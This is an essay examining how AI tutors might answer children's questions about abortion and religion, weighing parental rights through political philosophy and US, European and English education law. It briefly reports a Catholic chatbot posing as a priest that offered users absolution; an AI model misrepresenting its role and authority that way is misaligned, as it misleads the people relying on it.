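Joel Feinberg argues that adults have a right to choose their own religion and way of life, and that although a child can't use this right yet, someone can destroy it before she grows up. His example, repeated in *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), is that cutting off a baby's legs violates her future right to walk. He calls such rights "rights-in-trust" and thinks children should reach adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible.

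Every upbringing closes some options, which is a difficulty for the idea that children have a right to an open future. An Amish childhood rules out many careers but makes possible a life that an outsider can hardly join at 25, so it is not obvious how to count the options. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that responsible parents deliberately put some possibilities out of a child's psychological reach. A girl who can't imagine enjoying cruelty has lost an option and is better for it. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, concludes that there is no distinct right of this kind, and that whatever is sound in the idea follows from children's interests or their other rights.

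I think Millum is probably right about the theory, but Feinberg's worry survives it.

A single answer about abortion at age 12 doesn't prevent a child from changing her mind at 20, but eight years of answers from a tutor that never mentions another view might.

In *The Great Sphere*, Eamonn Callan (1997) worries about servility, which roughly means living by someone else's will because one has never been able to consider anything else. He accepts that parents' rights matter as much as their children's, but argues that people have rights because they are equals, so no parent can claim a right to keep a child from meeting other ethical views. A woman who shares her parents' opposition to abortion isn't servile just because she agrees with them, but she would be if they had made disagreement unthinkable.

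### Sharing a belief and steering a child

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that children should have parents because a child needs adults who love her, have authority over her, and can be themselves with her. They conclude that parents must be free to say grace or take her to church, even though this will influence her. They also allowed parents a limited right to shape children's values deliberately, though in *Family Values Reconsidered* they admit that they had not been entirely clear about this right.

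Writing alone in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* (2020), Swift takes a stricter view. Parents may show a child their religion and hope she comes to share it, but they may not use their authority to steer her towards it or choose a school that will. An AI tutor set to teach the family's religion is much more like such a school than like grace before supper, because a child doesn't get to know her parents any better by reading their beliefs in a chatbot's words.

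Swift treats duties to other people differently. On this view, parents should deliberately teach honesty, and teach that others are equals whatever their skin colour, religion or gender. That applies to the case of the excluded classmate, but it doesn't settle abortion, because much of the disagreement there is about whether a foetus counts as another person.

Matthew Clayton, who criticised Hand's theory with Stevens, goes further in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013). He starts from the common liberal view that a state shouldn't promote a religion, because citizens don't choose their state, can't easily escape its force and disagree about religion. Children don't choose their parents either, and parents also make them do things. A small child has no considered convictions to override, but she will have some later, and may then reject what her parents did. Her parents can't predict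 those convictions and could raise her well without committing her to a religion or to atheism, so Clayton concludes that they have a weighty reason not to commit her to either.

Clayton argues that parents may serve meat to give a child a balanced diet, but not in order to make the child a meat-eater. By the same reasoning, a family could eat meat every night but shouldn't have an AI tutor defend the practice.

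Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, thinks Clayton's standard is too demanding. Clayton compares children to patients in a coma, on whom a surgeon shouldn't perform a nose job without their consent. Unlike those patients, children argue back and form values long before they are fully able to judge them. Hohl would let parents try to convince a child, provided they encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, and neither punish disagreement nor demand a show of agreement.

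Hohl holds that parents must also make sure other adults influence the child, and that adults known to share the parents' views don't count. An AI tutor that repeats the family's beliefs wouldn't count either. One that the parents can't adjust might help, although Hohl has in mind people such as godparents and neighbours, who spend substantial time with the child.

None of these philosophers was writing about AI tutors, so the table applies their arguments to the three designs.

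| | Send her to her parents | Let parents block abortion | Let parents set the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galston | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Gutmann | Yes, if she can discuss it elsewhere | No, if it stifles discussion | Only if she learns to weigh other views |
| Feinberg | Yes | Perhaps while she is young | Not if other views disappear |
| Callan | Yes | Not as a way to hide other views | Only if she meets other views |
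| Swift | Yes, and they may share their own | Not once she is old enough | No |
| Clayton | Yes, if they don't enrol her | Not to favour a creed | No |
| Hohl | Yes, if others influence her too | Only to keep out harmful views | Only with influences they don't control |

Most of the disagreement is about whether parents may take other views away. Far fewer of these writers object to parents adding their own.

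### What parents say they want

More survey data exists on whether parents worry about AI than on what they would like a tutor to teach. WORLD's *Should elementary students use AI tools?* cites a Common Sense Media survey of parents, in which nearly a third of children aged 8 and under used AI for learning. About a quarter of the parents thought it had helped their child understand schoolwork, and most saw no effect. In a 2024 study by Barna, a research firm that specialises in religion, a third of parents were strongly concerned about children's privacy with AI, but only 17% were looking for information about the technology.

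If so few parents are reading up on AI, many would probably leave a values setting untouched, and most children would get the company's default. Pew's finding that only about half of parents knew of their teenager's chatbot use also suggests this. The five parents in the PACEE interviews wanted to stay in charge, but they were talking about emotions and much younger children. Researchers could survey parents by showing them the three replies about abortion and asking which they would want their own child to read.

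### Choosing a tutor for its maker's faith

Some parents judge a tutor by who made it. WORLD, a Christian news magazine, describes Nate Fischer, a father in Dallas whose 10-year-old son practises mathematics with an AI tutor called Synthesis. Fischer felt he could trust it because he knew the values of its co-founder, who says he is a Christian. Fischer is not a typical customer, as he runs a venture firm that was considering investing in the company.

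A founder's faith is weak evidence of how a tutor will answer. A parent may be able to infer from it what the company wants, but the model's training and instructions determine what the child reads. That difference would matter a good deal when a child asks about abortion, though it hardly matters for fractions.

A chatbot built for one religion can still get that religion wrong. In 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. Users reported that it offered to absolve their sins, which only a real priest can do, and within days the group had changed the character to a layman. Father Justin wasn't a tutor, but a tutor sold to Catholic schools could make similar mistakes that are harder to notice.

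Jason Thacker, who directs a Southern Baptist research institute, warns in WORLD that the companies behind AI have their own worldview. He has his students research and discuss a question, then put it to a chatbot and analyse its answer. Parents could do the same at home with any AI tutor, without needing any settings.

### Hard cases

Parents disagree with each other. Suppose the girl's mother opposes abortion, her father doesn't, and they live apart. The parent who opened the account would speak for both. Requiring both parents to sign wouldn't work for single parents, and a company can't investigate marriages. The company can at least avoid claiming too much by having the tutor write "your mum believes" when only her mother filled in the form. Hohl points out that some children already hear very different views from their two parents, and that this seems perfectly acceptable.

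Parental settings should loosen with age. A setting that suits a girl of 9 may be absurd at 16, when she has read a good deal and decided that her parents are wrong. Clayton (2025), in *Independence for Children*, argues that children become entitled to adopt and pursue their own views of religion and the good life as they develop. Swift likewise thinks the balance should shift towards separation as they mature, and Hohl doesn't count teenagers as children for this purpose. The exact ages would be somewhat arbitrary, as they are for driving. A 16-year-old who asks for the arguments on both sides should get them, and she will probably look for them on another device if the tutor withholds them.

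Telling a child to "ask your mum or dad" can be dangerous if the child is at risk at home. A 12-year-old who asks about abortion may be pregnant, and the person responsible may live with her. No parental setting should be able to block information about getting help, and the tutor should always name somebody outside the family. Alerts need the same care, because sending them to parents, as OpenAI does, is right for most families but could be disastrous for a few. Rori's developers sent theirs to staff.

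Questions about the child's own identity are harder. If a girl asks whether it is wrong to be gay, she may be asking about herself. Sending her to her parents could force her to tell them before she is ready. If her parents have told the tutor they believe homosexuality is sinful, a tutor that asserts this would be condemning her. Swift notes that children who know their parents regard homosexuality as wicked may find it harder to live a life that is right for them.

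Her parents could answer that this is where their faith matters most. They are still free to tell her what they believe, and they know her and can see how she reacts. The tutor shouldn't deliver the judgement for them, because it doesn't know her as they do and can't see her reaction. It could explain that religions and families disagree, tell her that many people have asked the same question, and suggest someone safe to talk to. Other questions about identity belong with the family. A boy who asks whether he is still Jewish if he doesn't believe in God would learn more from his grandmother or a rabbi than from a chatbot.

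A parent who wants prejudice taught might write, "Tell her to keep away from children of that religion." Every philosopher in the table gives a company grounds to refuse. Ebels-Duggan argues that there is no reason to expect reasonable citizens to teach their children disrespect, but a company will also have unreasonable customers. The company would have to distinguish that instruction from a milder one, such as "We'd like her closest friends to share our faith." The tutor could pass on the milder one as the family's wish, but it should still tell the child that it is wrong to leave a classmate with nobody to sit with.

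### Closed upbringings and uniform tutors

Paul Hirst, an influential philosopher of education, grew up in a conservative religious home. As *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* recounts, he thought its emotional repression had distorted his understanding of himself and other people well into adulthood. He still thought his parents had been entitled to raise him that way, but he felt the wider community had owed him a less directive religious education to temper what he got at home.

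A tutor that parents could fully control would make such tempering less likely. Children in strict homes have usually come across other views anyway, through a library book, a talkative uncle or a teacher with other ideas. A child who takes all her questions to a tutor that hides other views has fewer chances to find them, and the tutor won't reveal them by accident, as a tired adult might. Swift values schools partly because they differ from home, and using the same tutor with the same settings in both places would remove some of that difference.

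The opposite danger is that every child gets the same tutor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have roughly the same default, which is to present a devout family's faith as one view among several. Galston fears governments that replace many family traditions with a single official culture, and a few companies could do something similar without meaning to. Andrew Robinson, a Canadian academic, argues that children's own wellbeing and autonomy justify letting parents pass on identities and values. Even Hand, who wants teachers to leave unsettled questions open, defends parents' right to raise children in their faith. According to *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, he doubts that parents do much harm by passing on beliefs that nobody knows to be true.

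Fears about closed communities have also been wrong before. In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, Galston recalls that Protestant Americans in the nineteenth century saw Catholic immigrants as a threat to democracy. Catholics soon became some of the country's most loyal citizens and were notably good at local politics.

A company can partly address both worries by letting parents add their beliefs to the tutor's answer but not remove other people's. The girl from the Catholic family would first read what her parents believe, in words they would recognise, and then learn that other people disagree. This won't satisfy communities that depend on their children not hearing other views. They can keep their children off the tutor, which is more honest than having it imply that nobody disagrees. If a school makes the tutor part of its lessons, parents lose that choice unless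 the law lets them have their children excused.

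## What the law says about parents, schools and moral teaching

In the United States, parents with religious objections can now have their children excused from some moral teaching in public schools. The U.S. Supreme Court established this right in *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al.* (2025), a 6–3 decision about storybooks in Maryland. That case concerned planned lessons. An AI tutor composes its answer to a question about abortion only after a child asks, so the school can't tell parents beforehand what the answer will be. European and British law rely less on excusing children and more on rules about how schools teach, which may suit AI tutors better.

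### German lessons and Catholic schools

In 1920, Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school in Nebraska, had a ten-year-old boy read Bible stories in German. The state convicted him under a law against teaching foreign languages to children who had not finished eighth grade, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and the Court held that this liberty included Meyer's right to teach and the parents' right to hire him. Nebraska wanted children to grow up speaking English and sharing American ideals. The Court considered that a fair aim, but it did not think that knowing German did children any harm that could justify a ban.

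In 1922, Oregon's voters passed a law requiring nearly all children aged 8 to 16 to attend public schools. A military academy and an order of nuns that ran Catholic schools sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). The Court accepted that a state may inspect schools and require them to teach what citizens need to know, but said it may not "standardize its children" by making them learn only from public teachers.

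Neither case gives parents much say over what a public school teaches. But both would matter if a state tried to ban every AI tutor except its own, because *Pierce* protects a family's choice of a private alternative.

### The flag salute and the Amish

In the early 1940s, West Virginia required pupils to salute the American flag and expelled those who refused. Some Jehovah's Witness children refused because their religion regards the flag as a graven image. The Supreme Court sided with them in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). It held that a public school may teach children what the salute means but may not make them declare a belief. The Court relied mainly on freedom of speech, so the rule protects children of any religion or none. A public school would break this rule if its AI tutor refused to start the next exercise until a pupil typed that abortion is acceptable.

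*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) went further. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish fathers kept theirs at home after eighth grade. High school would not have required the children to profess any belief. The Court still found that the law violated the parents' religious freedom, because it would take the children away from their community in the years when they learned to live and work as Amish adults. The fathers had shown that this could destroy the community, and the judges thought few other groups could show anything similar.

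### Mere exposure to ideas

Many parents object to much less than two years of high school. They don't want their child exposed to a particular idea, even if nobody asks her to accept it. For decades, appeals courts gave such parents little help.

In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), Christian families in Tennessee objected to a set of reading textbooks, partly because they covered evolution and women known for achievements outside the home. The appeals court ruled for the school because pupils only had to read and discuss the books, not profess a belief or do anything their religion forbade. One mother, Vicki Frost, had testified that her children could hear about other philosophies, but that if a book described one deeply enough to undermine their faith, somebody would have to tell them it was wrong. A tutor that only set out the main views on abortion would not satisfy her.

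In *Parker v. Hurley* (2008), two families sued the schools of Lexington, Massachusetts. In kindergarten, one boy had brought home a picture book that showed different kinds of family, including same-sex parents. Another boy's teacher had read his class a story in which two princes marry. The appeals court accepted that the school probably meant the story to encourage tolerance of gay marriage. But nobody had asked the boy to agree with it, and the judges found no sign of systematic indoctrination.

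### The Maryland storybooks

In the 2022–23 school year, Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons. The Supreme Court case concerned five of them, for children aged roughly 5 to 11. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince falls in love with the knight who helps him fight a dragon, and the whole kingdom celebrates their wedding.

At first, schools told parents when a teacher would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. The county's board of education ended both practices in March 2023, saying that schools could not handle the growing number of requests without disrupting classes and that other pupils might feel stigmatised when classmates left. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition against the change, and a group of Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

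Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a public school burdens parents' religious freedom if it makes their children attend teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs the parents want to pass on. The Court took the phrase from *Yoder* and applied it to picture books. Judges must consider the parents' particular beliefs, the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures children to conform. The majority found that the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, and that young children would take this as moral approval.

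The board had also suggested replies for teachers. When a child said that a character couldn't be a boy if he was born a girl, the teacher might answer, "That comment is hurtful." The majority took these replies as evidence that the lessons went well beyond exposing children to an idea.

Once parents show a burden of this kind, the school must prove that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it. The board failed, partly because it already excused children from sex education. It also could not tell parents to use private schools, because many cannot afford them. The board could keep using the books with other children, but while the case continued it had to give the parents advance notice whenever it used one of the books or anything similar, and let their children leave.

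### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, argued that being exposed to an idea differs from being forced to act against one's faith. She cited a 1988 case in which the Court let the government build a road through land sacred to Native Americans. The road would badly damage their religious practice, but it wouldn't compel anyone to violate their beliefs.

She also thought the majority's test had no limit. Parents might object on religious grounds to books that support women's rights, patriotism or eating meat. She asked how a teacher could respond, without undermining a pupil's beliefs, if that pupil called a classmate a sinner for not covering her head. Two of the 12-year-old's three questions resemble these examples.

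The dissenters have the better reading of *Yoder*. The Amish showed that a law threatened their whole community, and reading a picture book aloud poses no comparable threat. But the dissenters' rule would let a school press its moral views on small children for years, as long as it never made them profess anything. Sotomayor answers that ridiculing a child's religion could count as coercion. Patient, friendly persuasion presumably would not, and an AI tutor would probably persuade children that way.

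### How judges have used the decision since

The Maryland case ended on 19 February 2026 with a judgment that both sides accepted. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), the judgment permanently requires the board to notify parents about books, videos and other materials on family life and sexuality, and to let them opt their children out. The county will also pay the families $1.5 million, according to their lawyers (NTD, *Families Receive $1.5 Million After Supreme Court Victory Over LGBT Storytelling*, 2026).

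Similar disputes have reached California. Christianity Daily's *California Parents Sue School District Over LGBT Lessons After Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) reports a June lawsuit against the Sunnyvale district. Decision Magazine's *California Parents Win Gender Ideology Battle With School District* (2026) describes another district's agreement to provide notice and opt-outs. Religious parents don't win every case. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) report in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* that the Court refused this month to exempt a Maine boy from required vaccines, though that dispute was not about teaching.

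The most detailed rulings come from Lexington and concern the same elementary school as *Parker*. A Christian father wanted his five-year-old son excused from all teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. The district called the request too broad and asked him to name particular lessons. The federal judge found that the father would probably win, and that even a book with only a subtle moral could burden his rights (Saylor, 2025, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Saylor left open whether a picture of two mothers, with no comment, would be enough.

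Saylor's *Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2025) required the district to give the father copies of any kindergarten material with LGBTQ+ content that it planned or expected to use that year. He would then list the items he objected to, and the district had to make "reasonable efforts" to keep his son away from them. If the district added more such material, it had to send him a copy as soon as it reasonably could.

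The father later objected to two more books, including *Pink Is for Boys*, which tells children that every colour is for both boys and girls. In February 2026, Saylor ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Notice to Court Regarding Further Contested Materials* that the district could use both. The father had described religious beliefs about marriage, gender and sexuality, but not about which colours suit boys. Saylor also declined to rely on speculation about how a teacher might use a book.

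### Parents whose objections are not religious

Atheist parents who believe that eating meat is a grave wrong may object strongly if a public school's tutor defends it, but *Mahmoud* gives them no right to an opt-out. In *Yoder*, the Court remarked that the Amish claim would not have been religious if they had rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did.

Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor L. Joe Dunman, who thinks the Court left questions unanswered by basing the parents' right on religious freedom alone. In *Meyer* and *Pierce*, the Court had based parents' rights on a liberty that every parent shares.

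Some states give parents more rights than the Constitution requires. Arizona lets parents withdraw a child from material they consider harmful, including material that questions their beliefs about sex, morality or religion. Minnesota makes schools arrange alternative teaching for children whose parents object to the content of a lesson, whatever the parents' reason.

### A tutor assigned by a public school

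No court appears to have ruled on an AI tutor's moral answers, so the points below about American schools are inferences from the storybook cases.

Suppose a public school gives every pupil a tutor, and the girl's parents are Catholic. If the developer instructions tell the tutor to explain that abortion is acceptable, her parents have a strong claim. The instructions resemble the replies that Montgomery County suggested to its teachers. The U.S. Supreme Court did not make the Montgomery County parents wait to see how a teacher used a particular book, so the girl's parents could probably sue before she had asked the tutor anything. Her age helps the school a little, because she is slightly older than the children in the Montgomery County case.

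Most tutors probably have no instructions about abortion. Her parents could then only guess at the model's replies. Saylor would not act on guesses about a book. The parents would need better evidence, such as a log of one-sided replies to other pupils or the results of their own tests.

A balanced reply is much safer for the school, because presenting views neutrally counts in its favour. Guiding the child to reason for herself may be riskier than summarising the main views. One couple in the Maryland case complained that the storybooks encouraged children to question their sexuality and gender and to dismiss religious guidance. A tutor that asks a seven-year-old to test her family's beliefs could draw the same complaint.

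Letting parents set the tutor's values creates a different problem for a public school, because the First Amendment also forbids government to establish a religion. If the school's tutor told a child "abortion is wrong because life is sacred to God", it would be asserting a religious doctrine. Saying "your family believes that life is sacred" would be safer because the tutor would only be reporting the belief.

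The school's position is strongest on the excluded classmate. Even if a parent objected to the tutor's answer on religious grounds, stopping pupils from shunning one another over religion is about as good a reason as a school can have for giving it. The school would still need to avoid insulting the parent's faith, because the majority refused to let Montgomery County protect one group of children from stigma by isolating another.

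### Giving notice of a reply that doesn't exist yet

A school can send parents a storybook before a teacher reads it in class, but it can't send them an AI tutor's replies in advance, because each reply depends on how the child phrases her question and perhaps on what she said in earlier sessions. The school also doesn't know when the subject will come up.

Human teachers also answer unexpected questions. Sotomayor asked whether parents could now go to court over such answers and impose scripts on teachers, and complained that the majority gave no guidance. The Lexington injunction gives a little guidance, since it covers only material that the school plans or expects to use. That would normally exclude a teacher's answer to an unexpected question. But AI tutor companies usually keep logs, and a school would struggle to call a question about abortion unexpected if the logs recorded a dozen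 pupils asking about it every week.

Parents could also blame the school's choice of product. Montgomery County argued that opt-outs were hard to manage because the books were part of ordinary English lessons. The majority replied that the board had created this difficulty itself, and Justice Clarence Thomas added that schools may not evade the Constitution by weaving offensive material through the curriculum. A school that buys a tutor able to discuss anything has arguably created a similar difficulty for itself. It might answer that it only wanted help with mathematics, but that defence would be stronger if it had restricted the tutor to the subject.

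### What a school could do

A school could notify parents of topics instead of replies. Before term, it could send them a list of the contested moral questions the tutor will answer, with the developer instructions that apply and several sample replies to each question, since replies vary. The school should send the list again whenever the company changes the model.

Parents could then choose topics for the tutor to refer back to them. Lexington wanted the father to name particular lessons, but an AI tutor has no set lesson on abortion for a parent to name, so the school would have to accept requests by topic. A software setting is also easier to manage than sending a child into the corridor. Nobody has to supervise her, and her classmates need not know. A school that refused would have a weaker case, because it could no longer argue that opt-outs disrupt the class.

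The setting will miss some questions. If it recognises 95% of questions about abortion, a pupil who asks 20 in a year will, on average, get one answer that her parents had declined. Saylor asked Lexington only for reasonable efforts, so a court might accept an occasional miss if the school had tested the setting and corrected the faults it found.

Logs can supplement advance notice but can't replace it. The majority thought it unrealistic for parents to rely on what young children report afterwards. A log is more accurate than a child's memory, but parents would still see it only after the child had read the tutor's reply. Sending the log home could endanger a girl who had asked for help. A monthly school-wide summary of what the tutor said about abortion would inform parents without revealing who had asked.

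In *Massachusetts Federal Court applies Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2026), the law firm Krokidas & Bluestein advises schools to adopt a written opt-out policy, record every request and their response, and consider requests even from parents who haven't filled in a form. The firm also quotes guidance in which the state, after the Supreme Court decided *Mahmoud*, told Massachusetts schools to keep using an inclusive curriculum.

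A school's easiest response would be to have the tutor refuse every moral question. Sotomayor predicted that schools without money for lawsuits would remove anything likely to cause objections, and they could make a tutor do this with one line of instructions. *Mahmoud* does not require this, because it lets parents withdraw their own child but gives them no control over what other children learn.

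### Companies that sell to families

The First Amendment limits government, including public schools, but not a company that sells a chatbot to families. If the company's chatbot tells the girl that her parents' religion is mistaken about abortion, they can complain or cancel the account, but they can't use *Mahmoud* against the company. The Supreme Court refused to let Montgomery County tell parents to go elsewhere, because the law requires them to educate their children and many can't afford a private school, whereas no law requires a family to use ChatGPT.

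The Constitution may even protect the company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. If a chatbot's replies count as its maker's speech, which courts have not settled, a state that ordered companies to present both sides on abortion might well lose in court. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat the chatbot Character.AI's output as speech.

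A school that buys a company's AI tutor remains responsible for how it uses the tutor to teach, as it is with a textbook. If a teacher tells the class to use a general chatbot for homework, the school is probably partly responsible for that too. It isn't responsible when a pupil uses the same chatbot on her own. Most children who study with AI use general tools, so *Mahmoud* probably doesn't cover most of the moral answers they read.

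### Objective, critical and pluralistic teaching

The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' right to have their children taught in line with the parents' own "religious and philosophical convictions", so atheist parents can rely on it too. But the European Court of Human Rights has treated this right mainly as a limit on how schools teach.

In 1970, Denmark made sex education compulsory in its state schools and spread it across ordinary subjects. Three Christian couples wanted their children excused, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976). It held that a state must make sure that schools convey knowledge in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not try to indoctrinate. If the state meets these conditions, parents can't object to schools including the subject in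 other lessons. Almost any teaching touches on somebody's convictions, so schools could not function if parents could object on that basis. The court also gave weight to Denmark's generous subsidies for private schools. Justices Alito and Thomas of the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view on both integrated lessons and the relevance of private schools.

*Folgerø v. Norway* (2007) shows how a school can fail the European test. Norway had replaced its separate classes on Christianity and on general ethics with one compulsory subject, in which Christianity had by far the largest part. Humanist parents could have their children excused from some activities but not from the whole subject. The court found a violation by nine votes to eight, partly because parents had to know the details of lesson plans in advance to work out what to object to. They also had to give reasons for their objections,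 which might mean revealing their beliefs.

Those objections would apply even more strongly to an AI tutor, because it has no lesson plan for parents to study. A European school that relied on opt-outs to excuse a one-sided tutor could therefore be breaking the law. If the tutor presented the main views fairly, the school would probably not need an opt-out. The European test suits AI tutors because a school can check whether its tutor meets it by sampling many replies, without having to predict any single one.

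The European Court of Human Rights has also been less inclined to see storybooks as a threat. Lithuania suspended distribution of a book of fairy tales, two of which featured same-sex couples, and later labelled it potentially harmful to children under 14. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the court found that these measures violated the author's freedom of expression.

### Political balance in English schools

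Sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 govern political teaching in state schools in England and Wales. Section 406 requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in any subject. Section 407 requires schools to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come to their attention at school. Many English state schools are academies, which have similar duties under separate rules.

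Judges have allowed a "balanced" presentation to give opposing views unequal time. When the government sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools in 2007, a father named Stewart Dimmock challenged the decision in court. The judge allowed schools to show the film with guidance notes that corrected or qualified nine of its claims. He took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, so a tutor need not give a weak argument as many words as a strong one.

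Section 407 handles a tutor's unpredictable replies better than American notice requirements do, because it applies whenever a political issue comes up, planned or not, and requires only practicable steps. A school could comply by choosing a tutor that usually answers political questions fairly, checking it, and having a teacher correct bad answers. But the section covers pupils at school or in activities the school organises, so it may not apply when a pupil uses the tutor at home.

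The two sections also cover political issues rather than moral ones. A tutor that argued for a change in abortion law would clearly fall under them. It is less clear whether they apply to a reply that only calls abortion wrong, but the moral and political questions are so closely connected that a careful school would assume they do. Whether to eat meat is mostly outside them unless it becomes a political issue, for example through a proposed meat tax. Government guidance from 2022 says that schools need not be neutral about racism, which suggests the same is true of religious exclusion.

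### The child's own rights

Most of these cases set parents against the state, and few judges asked what the child wanted. Justice William O. Douglas objected to this in *Yoder*. Of the three fathers' children, only Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her parents' religious objection to high school. Douglas agreed with the ruling in her case but thought the Court should hear from the others before letting their parents decide. He wrote that an Amish child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the community to do it.

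Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises the child's own freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Parents may direct her in using it, but only in a way that fits her "evolving capacities", and Article 5 sets much the same rule for her other rights. Article 12 entitles a child who can form her own views to express them on anything that affects her, and requires adults to give those views weight according to her age and maturity.

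These articles favour tutor settings that loosen as a child grows up. They would let a 15-year-old ask the school to lift an opt-out her parents had chosen, though the school wouldn't always have to agree. They also count against a tutor that pushes children towards any view, including the school's. In 2021, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's freedom of thought.

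The convention's practical force varies by country. The United States has signed it but is the only UN member that has not ratified it. The United Kingdom has ratified it, but only Scotland has made it part of its own law, since July 2024 and only within the Scottish Parliament's powers. English judges had already reached a similar principle in *Gillick* (1985), which held that a child under 16 who fully understands a medical treatment can consent to it without her parents' agreement. Nobody has decided whether that reasoning would let a child read both sides of the abortion debate against her parents' wishes.

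### Rules on AI in schools

Governments have issued many rules on children and AI in the past two years, mostly about privacy, safety and telling children when they are talking to an AI. The table lists some that are relevant to AI tutors.

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US children's online privacy rule | In force; companies had until April 2026 to comply with the 2025 changes | Parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13 |
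| US Department of Education letter on AI | Guidance from July 2025 | Allows schools to spend federal grants on AI tutoring and encourages them to involve parents |
| US executive order on "woke AI" | Issued July 2025 | Ideological neutrality in language models that federal agencies buy |
| Ohio's law on school AI policies | In force; the deadline was July 2026 | Every school district must have an AI policy |
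| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Reminders to minors that they are talking to AI, and protection from sexual content |
| England's product safety standards for AI in schools | Guidance, updated January 2026 | Filtering, monitoring and avoiding manipulation of pupils |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting age | In force since February 2025 | AI that exploits children's vulnerability and is likely to cause significant harm |

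The executive order comes closest to regulating viewpoint, but it applies to federal agencies, not local school districts. None of these rules covers how a tutor should answer a child who asks whether abortion is wrong. Consent to data collection doesn't help much either, because a parent can agree to let a company store her daughter's questions without learning anything about the tutor's answers.

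An older American law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, may matter more. It requires many schools to let parents inspect teaching material, including digital material. It also requires written consent before a federally funded programme makes a pupil take part in a survey or evaluation that reveals her religious or political beliefs. A tutor that asks the girl what her religion teaches about abortion, and stores her answer, might come under the consent rule. Her parents could use the inspection rule to ask to see the developer instructions. The school might reply that instructions the child never sees are not teaching material, and it might not have a copy to show them.

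## What the tutor should disclose

A parent who asks a school for an AI tutor's developer instructions wants to know whose rules shape its answers. She may also want to know whether the tutor favours a side on abortion and what it has told her daughter. A company could disclose one of these and conceal the others. For example, its tutor might state an opinion without mentioning that the company's owner chose that opinion.

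### Four stances for a teacher

Teachers argued about whether to share their opinions long before AI. *Discussing Controversial Issues* (Kelly, 1986) describes four stances a teacher can take, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI tutor.

| Kelly's name | What the teacher does | What a tutor would do if asked about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial issues out of class | Decline the question |
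| Exclusive partiality | Promotes one view as correct | Argue for one side only |
| Neutral impartiality | Hosts a fair discussion and keeps her view to herself | Set out the main views and stop |
| Committed impartiality | Hosts a fair discussion and states her view openly | Set out the main views, then give its own and invite criticism |

Kelly preferred committed impartiality, in which the teacher states her own view and still gives the other side a fair hearing. This shows pupils that a person can have convictions and welcome criticism of them. A teacher who urges pupils to take a stand but never takes one herself sets a poor example, and they may suspect she is hiding something. Some pupils will copy a teacher who shares her view, so Kelly wanted her to praise good arguments against it, challenge pupils who only repeat it, and criticise it herself in front of the class.

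A teacher who keeps her opinion to herself can still steer a class, as Stenhouse's team recognised. EdCan, a Canadian education network, follows Kelly in rejecting the common assumption that such a teacher is being fair: "Neutrality is a personal stance; impartiality is a pedagogical discipline."

Some teachers have been less keen on Kelly's advice. *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006) reports interviews with 12 secondary school teachers in a rural county in the northeastern United States. They generally rejected disclosure and preferred to be impartial facilitators, partly because they couldn't count on the tolerant atmosphere that disclosure requires. The sample is too small and local to represent the profession, but the teachers' concern also applies to an AI tutor, which has even less control over the atmosphere because it can't see whether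 a child looks intimidated.

### How students respond to a teacher's opinion

*The Political Classroom* (2015), by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, draws on a much larger study of 1,001 students and 35 teachers at 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin between 2005 and 2009. Hess and McAvoy gave the students questionnaires, watched lessons, interviewed teachers and students, and contacted some students again after they left school.

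Some of the teachers shared their political views and others kept quiet. Most students thought it was fine for a teacher to give an opinion as long as she didn't push it on them, and few believed it had changed their own. Hess and McAvoy concluded that neither practice is right for every class, and that teachers should decide by considering their students, the issue and the community. They also warned of "political seepage", in which teachers who choose to keep quiet give their views away through jokes and asides.

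The students' belief that their teachers hadn't influenced them is weak evidence, since adults in the trolley experiments believed the same about ChatGPT and many were wrong. The study also can't isolate the effect of teachers sharing their views, because teachers weren't randomly assigned to share or withhold them.

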